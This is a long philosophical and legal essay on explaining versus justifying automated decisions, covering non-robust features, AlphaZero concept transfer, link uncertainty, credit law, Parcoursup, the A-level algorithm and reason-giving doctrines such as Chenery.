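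Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that such patterns, known as non-robust features, capture anything important about the objects. A developer can train a classifier to recognise cats by a meaningless mark added to the images, but that does not make the mark a real feature of cats. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether other learning methods could use the same patterns, including methods that learn by filling in missing parts of an image or by removing noise. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, Ilyas and colleagues had reported an accuracy of 0.823 for a classifier trained on non-robust features and 0.854 for one trained on robust features. Across the four learning methods that Li and colleagues compared, the worst result for non-robust features was 31% of what the same method achieved with the original images, compared with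 79% for robust features.

There is good evidence that the invisible patterns are tied to one way of training, but a pattern that only one method can exploit may still be real. The success that Ilyas and colleagues found is also limited, because their test photos came from the same collections as the training photos. The patterns might therefore reflect how people gathered and processed the images rather than the cats and dogs themselves. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether such patterns are proper objects of scientific study or by-products of the models' processing. He thinks nobody can tell without a better account of what makes something an artefact.

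Ilyas and colleagues also argue that if a model relies on patterns people cannot see, a method that gives only explanations people find meaningful will hide part of what the model uses. Developers who want explanations to be both faithful and meaningful would therefore have to change how they train the model.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

An unrecognised reason may also be one that experts have not yet learned. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing only against itself and became far stronger than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched it for ideas that human players lack. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes each concept as a vector, or direction, in the program's internal activations. The researchers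 found these vectors by convex optimisation and kept a concept only if another program could learn it from examples and it added something missing from human games.

Four grandmasters then tried to solve chess puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%.

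The percentages suggest that each player saw only about 12 to 16 puzzles per phase, in which case the last gain came from a single puzzle. The study compared each player only with their own earlier score, so practice or easier puzzles could explain part of the improvement. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the program rather than good chess. This matters less here because AlphaZero's results against other strong players are independent evidence that its moves are good.

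If the gains are real, some of the world's best players had failed to recognise valid reasons but could learn them from examples within one study. Other ideas may be harder to pass on. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. The deeper layers may represent the same concepts in a form that is harder to detect, or they may use ideas that players have no name for.

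### Link uncertainty

In chess, anyone can check a strange idea by playing it, but ideas from most models are harder to check. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to represent, limits what people can learn from the model more than its complexity does.

Even a very simple model can leave great uncertainty about whether it explains the real world. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two types of coin on a board and moved any coin when fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own type. After enough moves, the board was segregated. Anyone can follow the procedure, but at first it showed only that mild preferences could produce segregation. It could not explain why real cities were segregated until researchers had evidence that such preferences influence where people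 move. That evidence came years later and was limited.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One identifies skin cancer from photos of moles. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so link uncertainty is low.
- Another, called Deep Patient, predicts dozens of illnesses from medical records. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, so link uncertainty is higher.
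- The third guesses sexual orientation from photos on dating sites. Shown five photos each of a gay and a straight person, it labelled them correctly 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the way people pose. Link uncertainty is very high.

The comparison gives good reason to think that outside evidence matters, but it cannot show that opacity does not matter, because all three networks are opaque. A researcher also has to know roughly what a network uses before looking for the right evidence. For example, nobody could object to the third network's reliance on grooming without first finding out about it. Sullivan accepts that people need to know a model's main decision points, and denies only that they need every detail.

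The asthma model raises a further difficulty because the connection it found between asthma and survival was real. Sullivan replies in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* that the data did not represent what the researchers wanted to know. They wanted to plan treatment, but patients with asthma were at low risk only because of the treatment hospitals were already giving them. Evidence for a pattern must therefore show that it will hold when people act on it, as well as that it exists.

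### Doctors auditing image models

In *Auditing the Inference Processes of Medical-Image Classifiers*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) studied five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from similar-looking marks on the skin. They used a generative model to alter each image until the classifier changed its answer, then asked dermatologists to describe the differences. The classifiers used some of the same features as dermatologists, such as the pattern of pigment in a lesion. They also used the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photo, which the researchers considered undesirable.

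Colour balance depends on the camera and the lighting, so it gives a doctor no information about the patient's body. Skin texture might reflect sun damage, which raises the risk of skin cancer, or only how a particular clinic takes its pictures. Researchers could find out which by comparing photos from other clinics with biopsy results, but not by relying on a dermatologist's opinion.

Audits of this kind also depend on the altered images being faithful to the classifier. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that a difference between two images may come from how the image generator represents a disease, or from the alteration procedure. Doctors who examine a realistic but unfaithful image would be auditing the generator rather than the classifier. The paper proposes taking evidence that the classifier already uses to detect a disease and transferring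 it to another image. The result may look less natural, but it stays closer to the evidence behind the classifier's decisions.

Choosing explanations because they look right to doctors would defeat the purpose of an audit. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, note that the developers of some explanation methods justified them mainly by how good the highlighted images looked, and that another method trains models to produce highlights that resemble human ones. They consider this a poor fit for medical research, which assumes that diseases exist independently of what anyone thinks of them. Such methods would tend to hide the colour balance that doctors should reject, as well as any new sign of disease they should investigate.

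### Predictive facts and legal grounds

A hospital can test an unfamiliar pattern using data from other hospitals, biopsies or a clinical trial. If the tests confirm it, doctors have a reason to use the pattern even if nobody yet knows why it works. A court cannot turn a pattern into a legal ground by testing it this way.

Santosh and colleagues found that models trained on human rights cases used information about which state was the defendant. Even if this information kept predicting violations reliably for the next twenty years, a judge could not rule against a state on the ground that it usually loses. Under the Convention, the ruling depends on what the state did to the applicant. A fact becomes a ground for a legal decision only when a legal source, such as a statute, treaty or precedent, makes it one.

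The missing premise is therefore more plausible in law than in medicine, because lawyers' training consists largely of learning these sources. It can still be false, since a model might draw attention to a forgotten precedent or a valid argument that every lawyer in the case had missed. Lawyers would confirm the argument by reading the precedent, and its record of predicting outcomes would be irrelevant.

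Unfamiliar patterns can also enter a legal decision as evidence. No criminal statute makes a DNA match an element of murder, but a match helps to prove that the defendant was at the scene. A court that relies on such evidence has to ask whether the pattern is real, as a scientist would, and whether the fact it proves is legally relevant. In medicine also, predictive accuracy doesn't always justify using a pattern. A patient's wealth might predict survival after a transplant very well, but most people would still object to allocating organs by it.

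### Credit as a mixed case

Lending combines the two kinds of validity. A lender can check even a very odd predictor of repayment, such as the day of the month on which people pay their phone bills, against repayment records. But lenders may not use some facts, however well they predict repayment. Selbst and Barocas list the grounds that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids, which include race, religion, sex and marital status. An American lender could not count marriage in an applicant's favour even if married people defaulted less often.

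The difficult cases involve facts that predict default and seem lawful to use, but whose use affects protected groups unequally. Selbst and Barocas imagine a lender whose model uses social media data. The data predict default reliably, but nobody can say why. The model refuses Black applicants more often than others, and some of those refused sue. In 2018 Selbst and Barocas thought US law very likely allowed such a claim without proof that the lender intended to discriminate. If so, the lender would have to show a business need for the practice.

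If the law required every feature to have an intuitive link to repayment, the lender's engineer could point only to a connection in the data, and the lender would lose. With records of how the team built the model, the engineer might show that the team had tested it with and without the social media data, and that including the data narrowed the racial gap. In that case, a ban on unintuitive features would have harmed the people it was meant to protect. The records might instead show that the team used the data because better information cost too much, which is a weaker defence. Selbst and Barocas claim only that a court should hear these reasons, not that either should automatically win.

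The same records would help the lender much less in the European Union. Even if a person's social media activity predicted default perfectly, it would be hard to classify as the financial and economic information that the Consumer Credit Directive allows.

Even an accurate prediction based on permitted facts can serve a bad purpose. Selbst and Barocas describe a lender who uses a sound estimate of default risk to find people in neglected communities who will accept interest rates higher than their risk warrants, because nobody else will lend to them. The objection is to the lender's purpose, not to the model, and an expert in credit risk would find nothing unfamiliar in the model.

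## Reaching a decision and defending it

The process that produces a decision may be quite different from the reasons its maker gives to defend it. Philosophers of science studied this difference long before anyone applied it to AI. In the nineteenth century, according to the encyclopedia entry *Scientific Discovery*, they began to distinguish between generating new knowledge and assessing it. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) gave the two their usual names, the context of discovery and the context of justification.

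Reichenbach observed that real thinking is vague and often skips steps. Psychologists study this thinking as it happens, while philosophers study a "rational reconstruction" of it, an orderly version with the missing steps filled in. The reconstruction resembles the proof a mathematician publishes rather than the way the mathematician found it. But philosophers may not invent it freely, because a "postulate of correspondence" ties it to the actual thinking.

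People now usually take the distinction between the contexts of discovery and justification to separate how someone came to accept a claim from whether the claim is justified. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, argues that Reichenbach meant something narrower. Reichenbach gave philosophers three tasks: describing scientists' arguments, criticising them and advising scientists on their choices. On Aufrecht's reading, the context of justification covers only the first task, so a reconstructed argument may still contain logical errors for a critic to find. *Criticizing a Difference of Contexts* also notes that Reichenbach did not call the distinction normative.

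The older version helps with the refused loan because it separates the calculation that produced the score of 0.8, the argument in the lender's letter, and the assessment of that argument. A lender that sends a clear, well-organised letter has defended its decision, but the defence may be bad.

### Hunches and judicial opinions

The American legal realists, a group of lawyers and scholars most active in the 1920s and 1930s, drew attention to how judges decide cases in practice. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in 1929 that he studied a case, brooded over it and waited for a hunch about the just result before looking for legal reasons to support it. Jerome Frank argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that judges generally work backwards from a conclusion to the premises.

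In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), Richard Wasserstrom argued that the reasons in a written judgment matter even if the judge reached the decision some other way, because discovery and justification are separate processes. He imagined a scientist who finds a cancer vaccine by drawing a chemical formula out of a hat. Doctors can still test whether the vaccine works. In the same way, a lawyer can test a judge's argument without knowing where the idea came from. Wasserstrom proposed a two-step test: the decision must follow from a legal rule, and the rule must itself be justified by its consequences.

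Later legal theorists made a similar separation for legal arguments in general. Jerzy Wróblewski, and then Robert Alexy in *A Theory of Legal Argumentation* (1978), called a decision internally justified if it follows from its premises, and externally justified if the premises are themselves defensible. The lender's argument is short:

1. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold.
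2. This applicant's estimated risk is 0.8, which exceeds the threshold.
3. Therefore the lender refuses this applicant.

The conclusion follows, so the internal justification is complete. The SHAP breakdown supports the second premise by showing how the model arrived at 0.8, but it contributes little to the external justification. For that, the lender needs credit records to establish that the applicant defaulted twice, statistics to establish whether about 80% of people with this score fail to repay, and consumer law to settle which facts it may count. The threshold is a policy choice, so the lender also has to argue that it strikes an acceptable balance between losses and refusals. An applicant whose defaults came from a short illness can accept every step of the logic and still object that the first premise is too crude.

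### Górski's argument

Górski uses the distinction between discovery and justification to argue for a broad reading of the right to explanation in European credit law. The argument has five premises:

1. How people reach a decision differs from how they justify it.
2. Technical explanations describe how a model reached its output, so they belong to discovery.
3. Nobody expects a judge to report neuron firing patterns, emotions or wandering thoughts. People expect reasons based on the facts and the law.
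4. The right to explanation exists so that consumers can understand a decision and protect their interests.
5. Technical explanations do not enable ordinary consumers to do this.

Górski concludes that the right must include a legal justification, which sets out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them. Despite its title, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* proposes keeping the technical explanation and adding this justification to it.

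The evidence for the fifth premise comes partly from Górski's own earlier studies. Lawyers who received texts with the influential passages highlighted were unsure how to interpret them, and tax lawyers found technical explanations completely unlike the material they normally work with. If trained lawyers struggle, most loan applicants probably will too. But these studies tested particular formats, and a clearer one might work better.

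Even if all five premises are true, it does not follow that consumers need a legal justification. Górski often describes what they need as "actionable knowledge", which a lender can provide without justifying anything. For example, an applicant would know exactly what to do if the lender gave them Tajouri and colleagues' counterfactual, that they would get the loan by earning 100 euros more a month.

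Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* explains why such advice is not enough. The advice helps people get what they want, but it also gives the institution more power over them, because they have to follow advice they cannot question. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents to move house or seek psychiatric treatment if they want to keep their child. Most parents would feel they had to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them.

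Górski's argument is therefore stronger when it rests on the consumer's ability to challenge a decision. An applicant who wants to dispute a refusal needs to know which facts, rules and policies the lender relies on, and a counterfactual leaves most of them out.

### When nobody examines the result

The comparison with judges is weaker when a decision takes effect before anyone has examined the reasons for it. A judge who has a hunch must still write a judgment, and sometimes the argument fails on paper and the judge decides the other way. The hunch is harmless because the judge can test it before it affects anyone. A lender's software may refuse an applicant as soon as the score crosses the threshold. If the employee who writes the reasons afterwards cannot reverse the refusal, it will stand even if the employee finds that there are no good reasons for it. Calling the model's computation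 "discovery" therefore assumes that someone will examine the result later.

Górski partly addresses this by comparing a credit score to an expert witness's opinion. A Polish court is not bound by an expert's opinion and cannot justify its judgment simply by saying that an expert has decided the matter. A bank should likewise give its own reasons. This is a good standard, but Górski acknowledges that Polish courts rarely depart from expert opinions in practice. Loan officers could easily do the same with credit scores. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials relied on a risk-assessment tool because the "computer said so", and the tool contributed to discrimination against families. In the American case of *Loomis*, by contrast, the courts accepted the use of COMPAS, whose workings were a trade secret, where the decision had a separate rationale.

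The comparison also hides a difference between neurons and models. A judge's neurons are not a premise of the judgment, but a model's learned rule can be a premise of the lender's argument. Nobody at the bank may have chosen to penalise repaid defaults, for example, yet the software may apply that rule to every applicant. The bank cannot defend the rule before finding out what it is, and finding out takes a technical investigation. Technical explanation therefore does more than describe how the decision came about, because it identifies a premise that needs external justification. (Whether the reasons offered in defence must also have caused the decision is a further question.)

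There is also useful information about how a decision was made at a level between neuron firing patterns and legal argument. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, points out that institutions can explain human decisions without analysing anyone's private motives. They can show what procedure they followed, what evidence they used, whether they treated similar cases alike and who authorised the decision. A lender that uses a model can keep records of the same things.

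A lender can do some of the examination before anyone applies, by checking the model's accuracy, finding out which facts it uses and debating the threshold. This works for questions that arise in every case, but the lender can't anticipate every illness or clerical error, so someone must still be able to reconsider individual refusals.

Górski suggests that language models could eventually write the justifications, using the facts of the case and the output of technical explanation methods. Because language models can state falsehoods convincingly, they would be supported by a layer of logical rules that express expert knowledge. Timing would also matter, because a language model that writes only after the refusal is final will produce a fluent defence of every decision, good or bad. It could help more if the lender had to suspend a refusal whenever the system failed to find a sound argument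 for it.

### Convincing the person affected

A defence needs an audience, and Tajouri and colleagues think it should be the person who receives the decision. They draw on Chaïm Perelman, a legal theorist who judged an argument by whether it wins the reasoned agreement of its audience, and on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished several kinds of rational action. From these they derive four models of how to account for a decision. Each can serve as an explanation or as a justification. For the refused loan, they might look like this:

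| Model | Explanation | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | How the software calculated 0.8 | The model meets scientific standards |
| Norm-oriented | Which rules the designers built in | The refusal complies with accepted rules |
| Expressive | What the designers valued, such as low losses | The lender acted on values the applicant shares, such as avoiding unpayable debt |
| Communicative | A conversation that helps the applicant understand | A conversation in which both sides test the reasons |

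A norm-oriented explanation has to include the rules that actually shaped the system, but a norm-oriented justification may rely on a rule that nobody considered at the time. Tajouri and colleagues prefer the communicative model when the two sides have different interests, as a lender and a refused applicant usually do.

However, winning someone's agreement is a doubtful test of a justification. Tajouri and colleagues describe an employer whose software rejects everyone who lives outside a wealthy neighbourhood. The employer says that hiring local people supports the community. Many people would accept that reason, but the real purpose may be to exclude poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants. A disappointed applicant may also reject a good reason. Tajouri and colleagues sometimes ask instead for reasons that a reasonable person could accept even while disagreeing with the outcome. This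 is a better test, but it no longer depends on what the actual recipient thinks.

Their case study is university admission in France. Since 2018 a national platform called Parcoursup has matched school leavers with university courses. It replaced a system that often used lotteries for oversubscribed subjects, a practice that France's highest administrative court found to have no legal basis. Applicants list up to ten choices without ranking them. Universities assess applicants by their own criteria, some by hand and some with local algorithms. The platform uses the Gale–Shapley algorithm, which is designed to produce a stable matching, in which no applicant and course both prefer each other to the match they have.

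Rejected applicants file about 23,000 appeals a year with the regional education authorities. They can also write to the universities, and a single department may receive between 500 and 1,000 such requests. Many get a standard reply. Tajouri and colleagues find that the system fails under all four models:

- The technical help explains the platform, but applicants want advice about which courses to choose.
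- The ministry points out that the system is lawful, but applicants complain that it does not reward merit.
- Families feel that the process is dehumanised and disregards the applicant's worth.
- There is hardly any opportunity to discuss a rejection with the people who made it.

Stated reasons can also conceal the real ones. A law programme director said that staff selected Master's students by their grades, although the regulations prohibited this. The platform for Master's courses then gave a "satisfactory" rating as the reason for rejection, since the admitted applicants had been rated "excellent".

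Much of this evidence comes from a book about people who contested their rejections, so it probably overstates the general discontent. In a 2019 survey, 27% of students called Parcoursup unfair. The case study also doesn't test whether dialogue would work better. Dialogue could correct mistakes and expose the hidden use of grades, but a university with more excellent applicants than places would still have to reject some who deserved admission. Discussing their individual merits won't explain why they were rejected. The university has to defend its selection criteria, and the government has to defend the number of places.

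*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) also addresses the people affected, but does more to help them disagree. Kolářová and Schmude distinguish local justifications, which concern one person's outcome, from global ones, which concern the whole system. In their view, a good justification states the values behind a system, presents several points of view, invites challenge and suits the relationship between the institution and the recipient.

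They sketch two examples for a system the Austrian employment agency planned to use for rating jobseekers' chances of finding work. One sets out arguments for and against the claim that misclassification could harm people. The other lists the ethical principles the agency said had guided the system. They suggest adding a second sheet that reports whether the agency met those principles, which seems essential because an agency can list principles without following them.

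Kolářová and Schmude did not test these designs on jobseekers. The best evidence they cite is an earlier study in which community members helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food. Participants chose how to weigh factors such as income and travel time, and became more willing to accept decisions that favoured someone else. But they had helped make the rules, so the result may not carry over to people who only receive a leaflet about them. Kolářová and Schmude also warn that a justification can satisfy readers while the system discriminates against them, so justifications need factual explanations to support them. They want institutions to remain responsible for checking their own systems, since few individuals have the time or knowledge to do so.

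### Defending a whole system to the public

Lazar thinks the duty to explain is owed primarily to the political community. Automated systems give a few people power over many, and that power is legitimate only if a reasonably competent citizen can determine that those who hold it follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it. Lazar imagines a town that secretly appoints 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of their names. When one of them orders you to pick up some litter, neither of you can establish that the order has any authority. Lazar concludes that the town has not given the constables any authority.

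For this reason Lazar considers a "mere justification" insufficient. It can show that a decision was good, but not how officials reached it or whether they were entitled to make it. Explanations are also needed when a decision was bad and nobody can justify it. Officials don't have to explain every decision in advance if they can do so when asked. They can often meet this duty by explaining the system as a whole. If publishing the explanation would let people cheat the system, officials can give it confidentially to the public's representatives.

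This argument applies most clearly to governments. Lazar distinguishes institutions that act in the public's name from companies that only have the public's permission to operate, as private companies in a market usually do. Such a company must still be able to show that it is authorised to act as it does, but it may not have to meet all the procedural standards that bind a state agency.

Pamuk wants public officials to go further and defend their political choices. An official could try to justify five things: the individual decision, the rule, the goal the system pursues, how well its developers trained it for that goal, and its effects on society. Technical explanations concentrate on the first two, but Pamuk would focus on the other three because citizens can understand and debate them even when the rule is too complicated to follow.

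The main example is the algorithm that the British government used to assign A-level grades after the pandemic forced it to cancel the exams. Universities rely on these school-leaving grades. The algorithm, which did not use machine learning, combined each school's past results with the school's ranking of its pupils. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. With a counterfactual explanation, such a student might have been told to rank higher in class, which would have placed a further burden on the people the system treated worst. The government instead explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to past years. Pamuk argues that this explanation allowed the public to trace the unfair results to particular choices. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator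 and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

The case is weaker evidence for system-level justification than Pamuk suggests. A whole year group of students received their results at once and could compare them with their teachers' predictions, so they might have protested whatever the government said. Refused borrowers rarely know one another, so an official account of who loses under a lending system is more important for them.

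Pamuk also uses the case to argue against Lazar, because the algorithm was properly authorised, followed rules and did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. But Lazar holds that power must serve a justified purpose as well as follow proper procedure, so the public could reject the algorithm for lacking such a purpose. Pamuk's more important point is that the standards for judging a purpose are open to political debate and cannot simply be taken from existing law.

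Publishing information is not enough to start that debate. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model to estimate the risk that a child will be harmed at home. The county released much of its data and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the model is racially biased, and Pamuk reports that officials have not defended its goals and trade-offs in a forum that reaches the families most affected.

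A system-level justification does little for a borrower who defaulted because of an illness. The public might reasonably approve of the lender's policy even if the lender has applied it to the wrong person or ignored an obvious exception. Separating the premises of the lender's argument helps us decide who should examine each one. The applicant knows best whether the defaults happened and why. Statisticians can check whether a score of 0.8 means what the lender says it does. Legislators and regulators, who answer to the public, should decide which facts lenders may use and how many creditworthy people a lending system may turn away.

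## Motivating reasons and normative reasons

In philosophy, a motivating reason is the consideration that moved someone to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of an action whether or not it moved anyone. A lender can therefore defend refusing a loan with a good reason that played no part in its decision. Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference with John, who fears he has caught a blood-borne disease. When a donation van visits his university, he gives blood for the first time because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His wish for a test explains the donation but does not justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting any patient at risk.

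The two kinds of reason can also differ when the action is good. If John turns out to be healthy and his blood saves someone after a car crash, there was a strong normative reason for him to donate, but it was not the reason he donated.

Some philosophers add a third kind, explanatory reasons. In an example that *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) takes from Maria Alvarez, a man punches Peter because Peter has betrayed him. The betrayal motivates the punch. The man's knowledge of the betrayal helps to explain the punch but does not motivate it. The book raises the question of which kind of reason explainable AI should look for. A credit model presumably has no opinion about what counts in favour of a refusal, so strictly speaking it has no motivating reasons, and Babic and colleagues accept that machines have no readily discernible motivations. But they also describe the actual reason for an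 action as the one without which it would not have happened. That test also works for models, because people can ask which facts an output depended on.

### The argument for justifiability

Babic and colleagues use the distinction to argue that people should ask AI systems for justifications instead of explanations. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An effective explanation of a decision gives the motivating reasons for it.
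2. Post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP cannot supply these for a model that people cannot read.
3. A justification needs only normative reasons.
4. People can find normative reasons for a model's decisions by moral argument, without knowing how the model computes them.
5. So a model that nobody can explain may still be justifiable, and if it is also reliable, people can trust it.

The second premise relies on the failings of local approximations. It is too strong if it covers every technical method, because changing an input and running the model again reveals something about what the output depends on. Babic and colleagues first say that LIME and SHAP give normative reasons at most, but later say that they don't give good normative reasons either, because an automated approximation does not reliably track moral considerations. The later view is more convincing, as the breakdown of the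 loan score showed.

The third premise matters most, and Babic and colleagues support it by comparing AI systems with courts. An American federal appeals court usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. If the judge is a former prosecutor who tends to favour the police, the appeals court still reviews the written opinion, not the judge's sympathies. Similarly, a judge deciding whether "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act include wetlands may privately want to protect wetlands. The interpretation is still only as good as the arguments for it, such as that wetlands generally connect to rivers.

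Babic and colleagues' main AI example is a queue for kidney transplants in which a model has ranked a patient called Tom fairly low. To justify his place, someone would compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected years of healthy life with those of the other patients, and might also accept some limits regardless of the consequences, such as ignoring race. Babic and colleagues then imagine an extreme version with 100 patients. Fifty are Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health, and fifty are White, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health. The White patients get the first 50 places, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify this ranking.

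It is fairly easy to invent a justification. In another of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, and they think this rule could remain acceptable even if it favoured White patients, provided those patients really were sicker. The kidney queue fits the same rule exactly. The rule is more doubtful for transplants, because very ill patients may not survive the surgery, but it is a respectable medical principle. A hospital whose model ranked patients by race could publish "sickest first" as its justification, and nobody could refute it just by looking at the queue. To test it, someone would have to change a patient's race or health in the records and see whether the patient's place in the queue changed.

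Babic and colleagues also consider whether a lottery could justify the queue. They think a lottery is usually the wrong way to allocate organs, but that someone could defend the result as procedurally fair. That defence depends on whether anyone held a lottery, which is a fact about how the queue came about. A fair lottery would put all 50 White patients first about once in 10<sup>29</sup> draws, so Tom could reasonably ask for proof that one took place.

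### Good reasons that played no part

Suppose a loan officer guesses an applicant's ethnicity from her surname and refuses the loan without opening her credit file. The file shows debts so large that any careful lender would have refused her, and the bank's letter then cites those debts. Most people would say the bank had wronged her, but on the third premise the refusal is justified, because the debts are real and are a good reason to refuse.

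*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* describes a category that matches this reaction. Philosophers call a response "fitting" if the agent gets things right, which can depend on the agent's reasons. Suppose two people give the same amount to Doctors Without Borders, one because people are dying and the other because most doctors have brown eyes. Their donations do equal good, but only the first person gets things right. The paper lists "justified" among the fittingness terms, so on its classification the loan officer's response was not justified, even though there was a justification for refusing the loan.

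One way to defend the third premise is to judge the action separately from the person. T. M. Scanlon, whose definition of a normative reason Babic and colleagues quote, argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that people's reasons usually affect what their actions mean rather than whether the actions are permissible. On this view, the bank was entitled to refuse the loan even though the officer acted with contempt. But the applicant has a complaint about the bank's rule as well as the officer's attitude. Although the letter suggests that she could get a loan by paying off her debts, she will be refused again if the same officer handles her next application.

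Babic and colleagues could also reply that a justification should cover the whole system. They allow people to examine how a process works over time and how it distributes benefits and harms. A lender that refused people for their ethnicity would refuse some who had no debts, and comparing similar applicants would expose the discrimination. This is a good reply when there are enough similar applicants and someone compares them. But the comparison is evidence about what the lender's decisions depend on, and the third premise was supposed to make such evidence unnecessary.

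Much of discrimination law also concerns the actual grounds for a decision, although some claims concern unequal effects. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the US Supreme Court considered a good reason for a dismissal that had played no part in the decision. Christine McKennon, who was 62, claimed that her employer had dismissed her because of her age. During the lawsuit, the employer learned that she had copied confidential documents and said it would have dismissed her for that alone. The Court held that this did not defeat her claim, because the employer could not have acted on something it did not know. But it did limit what she could recover. She would not normally get her job back, and back pay would generally stop at the date of the discovery.

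This division also makes sense for the loan. The debts bear on whether the bank should lend her the money now, and it probably should not. But the bank still treated her unlawfully, and it may owe her something else for that.

### Grounds given at the time

Courts that review US government agencies judge a decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it made it, a rule that fits the third premise badly. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had approved a company's reorganisation on condition that its managers gave up, at cost plus interest, shares they had bought while the plan was pending. The Commission relied on earlier court decisions about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the order. The Commission's lawyers then offered another ground, its own experience of reorganisations, and the Court refused to uphold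 the order on that ground because the Commission had not used it when making the order.

The Commission reconsidered the case and imposed the same condition, this time relying on its experience and the statute. The Court upheld the second decision in 1947. Both decisions went against the managers, but only the second rested on grounds that the agency had adopted and that could support it.

The 1943 judgment also explains why ordinary appeals are different. An appeals court affirms a lower court's correct result even if the lower court gave the wrong reason. It cannot do this for an agency when the decision involves a judgment that Congress entrusted to the agency, because the court would then be making the agency's decision for it. Babic and colleagues therefore chose the legal comparison that best suits their argument. A welfare office that uses a model seems closer to the Commission than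 to a trial judge, since the office has the authority to weigh the facts. If its file contains only a score, a lawyer who later thinks of a good reason cannot show that the office decided the case on that basis. *Judicial Review of Commissioner HAL 9000* (2023) makes the related point that US courts cannot review the reasoning of an opaque AI adjudicator as they review that of administrative judges.

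*Chenery* mainly governs the grounds an agency states, so an agency could satisfy it by stating a false one at the right time. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) partly addressed this problem. The Secretary of Commerce had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, officially because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that the Secretary had wanted the question from early on and that Commerce officials had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence could support asking the question, but sent the decision back because the official reason was a pretext, an acceptable reason given to hide the real one. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies must "offer genuine justifications for important decisions".

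Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, use this case to argue that administrative law is concerned with motivating reasons. The outcome of the case fits their claim, but the claim overstates the general practice. Courts normally consider only the official record, and look beyond it only after what an earlier judgment called "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior".

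### How far the bribery exception spreads

Babic and colleagues admit in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeals court, but they call this an extreme exception. Yet a judge who takes a bribe can still write a flawless opinion, perhaps because the party who paid had the better case. If the bribe matters even then, good normative reasons are not enough, and other motives may matter too.

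American jury law suggests where the exception might end. Juries give no reasons, and courts generally refuse to hear jurors' testimony about how they reached a verdict. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court kept to this rule despite claims that several jurors had been drinking and taking drugs during the trial. But in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), it allowed testimony that a juror had said he believed the defendant was guilty because the defendant was Mexican. The Court did not first ask whether the evidence would have justified a conviction anyway.

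So the exception covers race as well as bribery, but not every bad influence. Drunkenness, hunger or a fondness for the police can also spoil a verdict, but any human decision may involve influences of this kind, and a court could never finish searching for them all. Race and bribery are different because they are forbidden as grounds for a decision. Babic and colleagues accept this about race when they suggest that Tom's race "should never enter into the decision-making calculus". A list of good reasons for Tom's place in the queue cannot show that his race played no part in the decision.

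The third premise should therefore require a justification to give good normative reasons and also show that no forbidden ground affected the decision. Showing this requires much less than a full explanation. A hospital can change the race recorded for each patient and check whether the queue changes, without knowing how the model works. It must also test for proxies such as postcodes. With this addition, the conclusion of Babic and colleagues holds in a weaker form, in which a model that nobody can fully explain may be justifiable, but only if someone has investigated it.

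### Having good grounds and relying on them

Epistemologists draw a similar distinction for beliefs. A person who has good grounds for a belief has propositional justification for it. If they also base the belief on those grounds, the belief is doxastically justified. Many philosophers think that only doxastically justified beliefs can be knowledge.

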